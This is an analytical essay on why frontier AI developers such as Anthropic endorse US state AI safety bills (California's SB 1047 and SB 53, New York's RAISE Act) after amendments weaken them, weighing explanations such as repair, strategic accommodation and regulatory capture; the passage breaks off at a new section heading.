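# Why AI developers support some regulation bills after they have been amended

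## How AI bills are amended and how companies take positions on them

Since 2024, US state legislatures have considered several bills on the safety of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The bills bind frontier developers, the companies that train those models. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers have often opposed such bills as introduced and then endorsed them (said publicly that they want the named bill to become law) after legislators weakened them. A weakened bill has fewer duties, a narrower scope, softer enforcement or smaller penalties than an earlier version, though it may still be the better bill.

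For example, California legislators amended Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 5 September 2025, dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes. On 8 September Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, announced its endorsement. Anthropic is the only frontier developer among the supporters listed in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September.

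It is unclear whether the amendments won Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and Anthropic endorsed it after the September changes. But Anthropic did not mention those changes in its announcement. It compared SB 53 with SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. The timing would be the same if Anthropic had liked the earlier text and waited for the final one.

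### Where a bill can change

A California bill starts in a policy committee, which may approve it with amendments. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* distinguishes author's amendments, which the bill's sponsor proposes, from hostile amendments, which another member proposes against the sponsor's wishes. A sponsor who makes a concession to a company's lobbyist normally does so through an author's amendment, so the official record may show the concession as the sponsor's own idea.

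The bill then goes to the appropriations committee, which looks at cost. According to a guide by the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group in Sacramento, a bill goes onto the committee's "suspense file" if its cost exceeds a fairly low threshold, which is $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate. Twice a year, the committees announce in one rapid hearing which of these bills will advance. They often amend the bills they advance, and the chairs typically give no public reasons.

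This step is the hardest for outsiders to observe. CalMatters (2025) reported that the two committees killed about a third of the 830 bills on suspense in the summer of 2024. Of the 2,403 bills that died in that two-year session, only 25 died because a majority of lawmakers voted no. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist, told the outlet that the work at this stage consists of talking with committee staff and members, above all the chair. A company that wants a clause removed has good reason to ask at this stage, and outsiders will rarely learn of the request.

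A bill that clears appropriations goes to a floor vote, then through the same steps in the second house, where legislators typically amend it again. The first house must then agree to those changes. Late amendments can also change a bill so much that policy committees hear it again in the final weeks, as Micheli (2025) describes in *A Quick Look at the Last Part of the California Legislative Session*. After the 5 September rewrite, SB 53 returned to the Assembly privacy committee, which had already passed it 10–0.

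California's governor can sign a bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does. The governor cannot send a bill back with edits as a condition of signing it, so any changes he wants have to be made before the bill passes or in a new bill. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom convened a group of academics to advise on frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 included some of its recommendations.

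### New York's second negotiation

In New York, the governor can also negotiate a chapter amendment with the legislature. The governor signs the bill in return for agreed changes, which the legislature then enacts as a separate bill.

1. Both houses pass the bill, usually in June.
2. The legislature holds it. The state constitution gives the governor 10 days to act, or 30 once the session is over, but the clock starts only when the bill arrives, and by custom lawmakers wait until the governor asks for it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted in June 2025 that a controversial bill can sit until New Year's Eve.
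3. The governor, the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private.
4. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues a memo outlining the changes.
5. The legislature passes the changes in its next session, usually between January and March. Until the governor signs that second bill, the original text is the law.

The agreement is informal. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, said in its 2023 explainer *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* that it knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed. The changes can be as minor as correcting a wrong section number, or they can defeat the bill's purpose.

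Governor Kathy Hochul uses chapter amendments more than any governor before her. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, counted changes to about one in seven of the bills that reached her, twice her predecessor's rate. In one of their cases, which did not involve AI, the legislature had passed a bill that put the owners of limited liability companies in a public database. A real estate lobby objected that the database could lead to identity theft, and Hochul's office got it removed in closed talks, so that only law enforcement and regulators would have access to the information. Reinvent Albany, which had backed the bill, said it would have preferred a veto. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, thought a chapter amendment was better than a veto because lawmakers can pursue the rest later. Advocates said that this is hard because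 momentum fades once a bill is signed.

This gives an industry a second chance to make its case, to a smaller audience, after the public vote. It also makes endorsements harder to interpret, because a company that praises a New York bill on signing day is praising a deal whose text may not yet be public. The memo outlines the deal but, according to Reinvent Albany, sometimes leaves out specifics.

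### What a company can put on the record

In California, a company registers its position on a bill by writing to the committee hearing it. The company can support or oppose the bill outright. It can also file "support if amended", meaning it will support the bill if legislators make the changes it lists, or "oppose unless amended", meaning it will oppose the bill until they do.

Depending on the committee, an "oppose unless amended" letter may be listed as opposition, listed under its own heading, or not listed. The 2026 rules on the Senate Public Safety Committee's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Public Safety* page count "oppose unless amended" as opposition but do not list its counterpart, "support if amended." The California State Senate's *Position Letters*, the 2020 rules of its housing committee, does the same and treats a "letter of concern" as no position. The Senate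 Human Services Committee notes neither conditional position. The Assembly privacy committee gave "oppose unless amended" its own heading in the SB 53 analysis.

Listed positions can also be out of date, because the Senate Public Safety Committee assumes an organisation's position is unchanged unless it sends a new letter. According to the SB 53 analysis, some groups may not have had time to react to amendments that had gone into print only the week before. An entry under "opposition" can therefore refer to an earlier version of the bill. Outsiders can't always check the letter behind an entry, either. California Policy Center's *AB 2063* describes a bill, introduced in February 2026, that would make the legislature post all position letters online from the 2027–28 session.

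Some of what companies do is less visible in public records. A company may go neutral, which usually means that it has dropped its opposition but will not help the bill pass. It may also "watch" a bill, which PRISM's *Bills of Interest*, a list kept by a risk pool for California public agencies, defines as following the bill in case an amendment calls for a different position. Or it may file nothing, which tells an outsider very little, because the company can still lobby the chair's office.

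A company may also let a trade association speak for it. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet filed a joint "oppose unless amended" letter on SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed no frontier developer among the opponents. The letter states the associations' position but doesn't show which members asked for it. A member company can therefore benefit from the opposition without publicly opposing the bill, but it can also be blamed for a letter it argued against.

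### What the bargaining is about

Most amendments to frontier AI bills fall into eight classes. The examples below come from the same committee analysis, which describes SB 53, SB 1047 and the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed. The cost estimates are partly inference.

- Scope thresholds decide whom the law covers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company above the line carries costs that a rival below it escapes.
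- Duties govern what a developer does with a model. SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut a model down completely and banned the release of one that posed an unreasonable risk. The cost is engineering work and, at worst, a cancelled product.
- Disclosure covers incident reports, reports on each new model, and the published safety framework, a developer's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. It takes staff time, may expose trade secrets, and gives the state promises to hold the company to.
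- Outside checks take two forms: an independent audit asks whether a developer keeps its own framework and the law, and an independent evaluation assesses the risks of the model itself. Either one costs fees and access, and the company loses the last word on its own conduct.
- Enforcement settles who can act and when. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General go to court over an imminent risk to public safety, before any damage. An order that halts a release could cost a company more than a fine.
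- Penalties set the price of a violation, which a company can budget for if the law caps it.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek monetary and punitive damages. This cost grows with the damage and is the hardest to budget for.
- Preemption means a higher level of government overriding the laws of a lower one. Here developers are usually buyers: SB 53 blocks local rules on frontier models, and without preemption a company has to comply with every local or state version at once.

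The maximum fines differ widely between bills. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first offence and 30% for later ones. The RAISE Act as first passed allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its full duties. The trade associations still called that excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty.

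Some of the industry's requests would have made a bill broader. The same letter objected that SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small developers of powerful models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. This may be sound advice, since Newsom's own expert group had warned against thresholds of this kind, but it may also be a way to impose costs on smaller competitors. The motive can't be determined from the wording of the request.

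### The main bills

Much of the evidence comes from three bills that reached a governor in 2024 and 2025. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) confirms that SB 53 became law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) give the dates of the RAISE Act's signature and of the chapter amendments that Hochul had made a condition of signing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the amended version's effective date.

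| Bill | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | California | Became law in 2025 |
| RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | New York | Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and its chapter amendments on 27 March 2026; the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

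### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why a company would support a bill only after legislators have cut it back. The early text may have had real defects that the amendments fixed. The company may prefer no state law at all but expect one, and so accept the mildest version on offer before a harsher one comes along. A less charitable explanation is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers a rule towards its own interests and away from the public's, then endorses the result. Finally, a developer may want to take costly precautions but fear falling behind rivals that skip them, and so favour a law that binds everyone, even a weak one.

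A company would issue the same press release under any of the four explanations, and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 contains a line that fits each. Anthropic praises the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", which suggests that it thought earlier problems had been fixed. It says that federal law would be best but that AI will not wait for Washington, which suggests that it settled for a state law. It notes that the bill would formalise what it and other developers already do, which a critic would read as an incumbent writing its own practices into law. It also warns that without the bill, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

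In the post, Anthropic also asks for greater detail about testing and for regulators to be able to update the rules. Amendments made three days earlier had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. Anthropic may have meant the request seriously, or it may have known that making it no longer carried any risk. The post is consistent with either explanation. Distinguishing between them requires evidence of what the company asked for while the bill could still be amended, and of how it responded to bills that would have burdened it more.

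## The view that amendments repaired the bills

The simplest explanation for a late endorsement is that the amendments improved a badly drafted bill. SB 1047 is a good test because Anthropic put its objections in writing while legislators could still act on them. Readers can compare those objections with the final text and with the company's response to it.

### The bill before Anthropic's letter

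Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had a main test that developers applied before training a model. They had to decide whether they could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The bill defined these capabilities by the damage they could enable, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

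Developers that could rule this out certified it under penalty of perjury and were exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers had to be able to shut the model down, follow all guidance from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and hold off on training if an unreasonable risk remained.

This required a judgement about a model that didn't exist yet. The bill's one shortcut was to show that the new model would perform worse on relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe. This shortcut didn't help a company trying to build the most capable model so far.

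Legislators first softened this test and then dropped it. By March, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that got the judgement wrong in good faith could stay in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off. By 3 July, legislators had amended the bill eight times and removed the test. The July text, renamed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework, that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They had to consider the Division's guidance but no longer had to follow it. The Attorney General could seek a fine for any violation,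 even one that had caused no harm.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called these duties "not onerous" because they applied to so few models and resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. But committee staff expected more work on the details, and they recorded Wiener's promise to keep revising the enforcement and whistleblower clauses. So even people who liked the bill thought it was unfinished when Anthropic wrote.

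### Anthropic's argument for deterrence

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company wrote that it "may or may not" support the bill if legislators made only some of the changes it requested.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the "safety core" of SB 1047: frontier developers should have a plan for catastrophic risks, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. Anthropic did not think the private sector had adequate incentives to manage these risks on its own. It attributed much of the opposition to the bill to clauses outside this core.

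Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise or stop a developer before any damage has occurred. It argued that this suits industries where good practice is already established, whereas AI safety was still a matter of original research. As evidence, it cited its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state office with no experience of building frontier models could easily choose the wrong standards, and developers would have to spend money complying with them.

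In place of this, Anthropic proposed deterrence, which would work in three steps:

1. Every developer of a model that costs more than $100 million to train publishes a safety framework. The developer decides what goes into it.
2. Before any harm, the state mostly enforces honesty. It can act if a developer fails to publish or follow its framework, or lies about it, and it can also act against an imminent catastrophic risk.
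3. If a catastrophe happens, and a framework that fell short of best practice materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

The third step is a real burden, and Anthropic defended it by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, because it had no realistic way to prevent the attack. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This is evidence against the idea that the company only wanted lighter obligations.

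Still, deterrence is weakest against the largest harms. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of liability stops growing once the possible damage exceeds that amount. Deterrence also works only on companies that believe in the risk. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, since "honest skeptics" could decline to guard against dangers they thought imaginary, "though they do so at their own peril", but other people would bear most of the harm if the skeptics were wrong.

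### What legislators granted

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August, as the bill left the appropriations committee. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained them one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The fund was one of the three advocacy groups that officially co-sponsored the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August.

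The table compares Anthropic's requests with the July text and the final text the California Legislature passed at the end of August. The outcomes in the middle column are interpretations of those texts, and a few could reasonably be rated one step higher or lower.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | What the final text did |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misrepresented frameworks and to imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted | Fines required harm or an imminent risk, but the Attorney General could seek an injunction for any violation |
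| Make the quality of a developer's framework a factor in whether it took reasonable care | Granted | Listed this factor with three others |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the size threshold | Partly granted | Abolished the Division but gave the Government Operations Agency its main powers |
| Delete the rule that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices | Granted | Deleted it |
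| Delete identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Refused | Kept the checks, with lower fines |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the framework | Refused | Also protected reports of unreasonable risk where nobody had broken a law |
| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | Partly granted | Moved the detailed record of tests from before training to before release |
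| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required tests are complete | Granted | Exempted reasonable evaluation |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Granted | Replaced the sworn certificate with a statement of compliance |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" | Partly granted | Left the definition alone but lifted duties that strictly conflicted with a federal contract |
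| Remove the catch-all for harms of comparable severity | Refused | Kept it |
| Publish a redacted framework instead of filing documents with the state | Partly granted | Required publication, and also gave the Attorney General the full text on request |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly granted | Let contractors rely on the developer's reporting process but still banned retaliation by them |
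| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted | Adopted the $10 million figure only |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Partly granted | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy but did not adopt secure storage |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | Kept 72 hours |

On this reading, legislators granted four requests, partly granted eight and refused four. Anthropic's own assessment was similar. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company believed, but was not certain, that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs".

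Anthropic's support fell short of an endorsement, since it never asked Newsom to sign the bill. It still disliked the Attorney General's injunctions and the new audit rules, and it listed the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower clause as problems that legislators had not addressed. But it thought the burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

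The August letter is the best evidence for the view that amendments repaired the bill. Anthropic had told legislators its objections before it knew how they would respond, and its opinion of the bill rose when they fixed part of it. Because Anthropic had promised support only if legislators made every change it requested, a company that wanted to kill the bill could have used their refusal to make some of them as an excuse to withhold support.

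The amendments also weren't all cuts. The July text required annual independent audits from 2028, and the final text required them from 2026. Developers would have had to publish redacted audit reports, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresented its findings would have faced fines. (The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, a year after the first audits, so the drafting still had problems.)

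### Who supported the amended bill

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright in a letter to Wiener, sent the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the US could keep its lead over rivals such as China only with a "clear federal framework". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also expected companies to leave California if the bill passed.

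Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He agreed that ideally Congress would handle the issue, but doubted it would. In a statement quoted in Computerworld's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill as lawmakers prepare to vote*, he added that by OpenAI's reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law.

OpenAI's main objection was to a state law on this subject, and no redrafting could have met it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) similarly called the requirements premature and a duplication of federal work. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted on 2 August, before the amendments, that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta was especially worried about its openly released models, because a developer can't control what other people do with a model once they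 have downloaded it. The repair view may therefore explain why Anthropic changed its position, but most of the industry did not do the same.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, supported the bill. He wrote on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, and that he had long favoured regulating AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. He didn't credit the amendments, so his support is little evidence of whether they repaired the bill.

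The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate had passed the earlier version 32–1 in May.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their training cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that left them out could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it set strict standards for even basic functions if a large model performed them.

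Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such approach to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

None of Newsom's specific objections was on Anthropic's list. Anthropic had counted the size threshold among the bill's merits because it spared smaller companies, and had asked for a power to raise it further. If the threshold was the bill's real defect, the amendments legislators made in August addressed other problems. In a post quoted in *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations and said that it left the companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

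### Which changes removed protection

Several of Anthropic's requests would have saved money with little or no loss of safety. Uniform pricing has nothing to do with catastrophes, and Calvin wrote that startups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences. The July text could have stopped developers from giving a model to outside testers until they had finished their own assessment, which would have made the assessment worse. Listing every test before training was impractical because a training run can last months and developers change their tests as they learn. Dropping the perjury clause made little difference because existing law already covers false documents submitted to a public agency.

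The case for removing customer checks is weaker. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements. That is a good reason to cut a state rule, but only while the federal one stays in force.

The amendments weakened pre-harm enforcement more than anything else in the bill. Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek a fine for any violation, but a court could order a developer to stop only if its model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text reversed this, requiring harm or an imminent risk for fines but not for injunctions. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so injunctions were still hard to get.

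Suppose a developer skipped half the tests in its framework and nothing went wrong. Under the July version of the bill, the state could have fined it up to $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train. Under the final text, the state could only have asked a court to order it to comply. Most safety violations don't end in disaster, so a fine that depends on harm will rarely apply. In its letter, Anthropic had asked for a smaller change that would have kept enforcement before any harm occurred, apparently including fines, for a developer that failed to follow its own framework or lied about it.

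The loss of the Frontier Model Division is harder to judge. The Division would have reviewed developers' annual certificates, published summaries of them along with anonymised incident reports, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The final text gave nobody those jobs. It moved safety guidance, audit rules and the size threshold to the Government Operations Agency, and it sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who has many other laws to enforce. Anthropic complained that the new regulators would lack first-hand experience of frontier models. This was true, but a state that never hires such regulators won't acquire the experience. The final text did require developers to publish their frameworks and audit reports, so outside experts could have done some of the reviewing.

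Two of the refused requests would have removed protection, and the argument about unsettled practice doesn't support them. The first was for a longer reporting deadline, and SB 53 later adopted one of 15 days. Anthropic said, plausibly, that a 72-hour deadline would distract people responding to an incident. But reportable incidents included the theft of a model, and 15 days is a long time for the state not to know about that.

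The second was the narrower whistleblower clause. Anthropic's version would have given no new protection to an employee who thought that the company was following its framework but that the framework itself was dangerously weak. This would weaken deterrence, because if the state relies on liability after a catastrophe, someone must be able to show what the company knew beforehand, and employees are often the only people who can.

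### How long practice stays unsettled

The argument that nobody yet knows what good practice is can only be temporary, and Anthropic presented it that way. In its August letter, it wrote that a prescriptive framework could make more sense "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. It compared such a framework with the detailed rules that often work in aerospace and car manufacturing.

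Two to three years from August 2024 is August 2026 to August 2027, a period that has now begun. This doesn't commit Anthropic to supporting prescriptive rules today, because the forecast was hedged and depended on practice having matured, which the passing of time doesn't prove. But anyone who uses the 2024 argument against a bill in late 2026 should have to show that practice is still unsettled. Anthropic didn't say what would count as settled or who should decide.

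In the letter, Anthropic also forecast that AI systems could enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years. By its own estimates, then, the danger might arrive before anyone was ready to write detailed rules against it. Anthropic proposed relying on incentives in the meantime. It said that publishing a framework would not be enough, because companies could declare very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It suggested liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules as stronger incentives.

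Whether amendments repair a bill therefore depends on what replaces the powers that legislators remove. Replacing state standards with liability changes the method of regulation, which is reasonable if safety practices are immature. By Anthropic's own reasoning, removing the standards without adding a hard incentive would reduce protection. The amended SB 1047 mostly passes this test because it tied the legal standard of reasonable care to the quality of a developer's framework, let the Attorney General seek damages, and kept the audits.

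The final text was also closer to Anthropic's timetable than a reader of the company's complaints would expect. It required the Government Operations Agency to issue its first safety guidance by 1 January 2027, about two years and four months after the letter. Developers would have had to consider that guidance but would not have had to follow it.

### Anthropic as a judge of its own burden

One objection to this view is that Anthropic would have had to obey the law it was helping to rewrite. A company has reason to call a rule unworkable when it is only expensive, and legislators may struggle to tell the difference.

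The letters show some sign of this. Legislators refused or watered down three-quarters of Anthropic's July requests, and the company still found the burden likely to be feasible, so some of them must have been preferences rather than needs. People normally negotiate this way, but it means a legislator shouldn't read such a list as a neutral engineering report. The duties Anthropic wanted to keep were also easy for Anthropic to meet, since it already had a safety framework and called it a reasonable burden.

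People who hold this view reply that Anthropic knew things legislators did not, because it had trained frontier models and applied its framework to two major product launches. Committee staff were unlikely to work out on their own why test plans written before training were impractical. If legislators ignored companies for having a stake in the bill, they would be writing technical rules without help from people who have tried to follow similar ones.

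Both points are right, but they apply to different requests. Anthropic's experience is good evidence of what a rule would cost and whether a developer could comply with it, but much weaker evidence of how much protection the public should give up to avoid that cost. The timing of tests is mostly a question of cost and feasibility. The reporting deadline is partly a question of how much protection to give up, and Anthropic's preference deserves no special weight on that question.

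People with the same knowledge but different interests also provide useful evidence. Calvin's organisation wanted a strong bill, and it accepted the point about testing. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. They thought developers could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. Many of them had done this kind of work, and some were contradicting their own employers. Their letter is good evidence that the final bill was workable, but they were writing about the amended text, so it doesn't show whether the July version would have been workable too.

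## The view that companies settle for the mildest law on offer

A company may endorse an amended bill because a mild law makes a harsh one less likely, even if it would still rather see the bill fail. This is strategic accommodation, in which the company adjusts to the options it has left without changing its preferences. On the repair view, by contrast, amendments change what the company thinks of the bill.

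### Positions and preferences

Political scientists have argued about this view for decades, mostly over why some employers backed pensions and unemployment insurance. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, a study of the early American welfare state, Hacker and Pierson (2002) call a position "induced" or "strategic" when it reflects what a group thinks it can get.

Their illustration puts possible laws on a line, with one group's favourites at the left end and its opponent's at the right. Suppose Congress considers only two options, both near the right end, and picks the one slightly further left. The group on the left has won the vote, but its opponent had more influence, because something kept every option near the left end off the agenda. So a company that gets the mild bill it asked for may still have lost the larger argument over whether to have a law, if nobody was proposing one a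 few years earlier.

*Bringing Power Back In*, Paster's review of research on business and social policy, describes a clear historical case. German employers helped to draft the law that created unemployment insurance, although they did not want the insurance. A majority in parliament did, and the business federations realised that they could not stop it, so they cooperated in the hope of influencing the details. Their later behaviour supports this reading. According to research that Paster cites, employer federations stayed opposed to unemployment insurance from the 1950s onwards and kept pressing for stricter rules on which jobs an unemployed person could refuse.

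Peter Swenson, another political scientist, argues that some American employers actually wanted the Social Security Act of 1935, because they already paid for company pensions and other benefits and a public scheme would impose similar costs on competitors that offered nothing. Paster accepts that some firms had this motive but considers such cases rare, since employers opposed new social programmes much more often than they supported them.

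A company's public position depends on both what it wants and what it expects to happen, so the position alone can't show what it wants. Hacker and Pierson call this the "problem of preferences", a phrase David Broockman used in the title of a 2012 article on business support for Medicare. Knowing what the company does when its expectations change helps show what it wants.

In 2009, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the law, and its main rivals opposed it. The FDA could restrict marketing and set product standards, but it could not ban cigarettes outright. For a company facing lawsuits and public hostility, the law may have been the mildest regulation on offer.

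But the Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco under existing law. Philip Morris still supported new legislation for most of the following decade, even though the ruling had removed the most immediate threat. Critics, who called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", explained this support by arguing that limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader.

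### When accommodation pays

Suppose the original bill would cost a company 100, an amended version would cost it 30, and having no law would cost it nothing.

- If the firm opposes the bill, there is a 40% chance that the original passes, and otherwise nothing does. The expected cost is 0.4 × 100 = 40.
- If the firm supports the amended version, there is a 90% chance that it passes, and otherwise nothing does. The expected cost is 0.9 × 30 = 27.

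The firm therefore supports the amended bill, even though it would rather have no law. If *p* is the chance that the original passes despite the firm's opposition, opposing has an expected cost of 100*p* and supporting costs 27. The firm would oppose the amended bill if *p* fell below 27%, even if its view of regulation stayed the same.

The milder the amended bill, the smaller the threat needed to make the company support it. If legislators cut the cost of the amended version from 30 to 10, supporting it costs only 9, and a 10% chance of the original passing is enough to make the company do so. An endorsement of a very mild bill is therefore weak evidence that the company feared a harsh one.

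The calculation also holds only if the firm's support makes the amended version more likely to pass. If it would pass anyway, an endorsement can earn goodwill but can't reduce the expected cost. Some firms may gain from a law, for example because it restrains their rivals. They would support it even without the threat of a stricter one, so the best time to tell them apart from the accommodating firm is after that threat has gone.

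In practice, companies have more than two choices. A company can praise the mild version of a bill while its trade association opposes both the mild and the strict versions, which may give the company goodwill and a chance that no law passes.

### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

New York's RAISE Act is a good test of this view because the legislature passed a harsher text. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said that AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He had shown the leading companies a draft in autumn 2024 and another that December. He said some groups responded in detail, while others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, gave no feedback and later paid for campaigns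 against the bill.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores initially demanded that developers have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. The bill that Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), accordingly required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers. It also allowed fines of up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for later ones.

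The sponsors dropped the audits and the whistleblower section before the vote, and replaced the percentages with fixed dollar limits. Bores's office thought New York's labour law already protected most of the whistleblowers. Cooley later listed both removals among the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, but the sponsors had made them before the bill reached her.

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, according to Open States (2025). The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one, if the computing power cost more than $5 million.

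Before releasing a model, a developer had to publish a safety framework, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

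The Attorney General could seek fines and injunctions for any violation, even if it had caused no harm. In California the year before, Anthropic had been willing to accept only much narrower enforcement before harm occurred.

Leaving New York would not have helped a developer much. Hacker and Pierson argue that business has more power over state governments than national ones because a company can move its investment to another state more easily than to another country, and OpenAI had used a version of this argument against SB 1047. But the RAISE Act covered any model deployed or operating in New York, so a developer would have had to give up its customers there to escape it.

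Critics had a fair objection to the release ban. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. A developer deciding whether to release a model would have had no earlier cases to go by, even though courts often interpret words like "reasonable".

### Hochul's substitute

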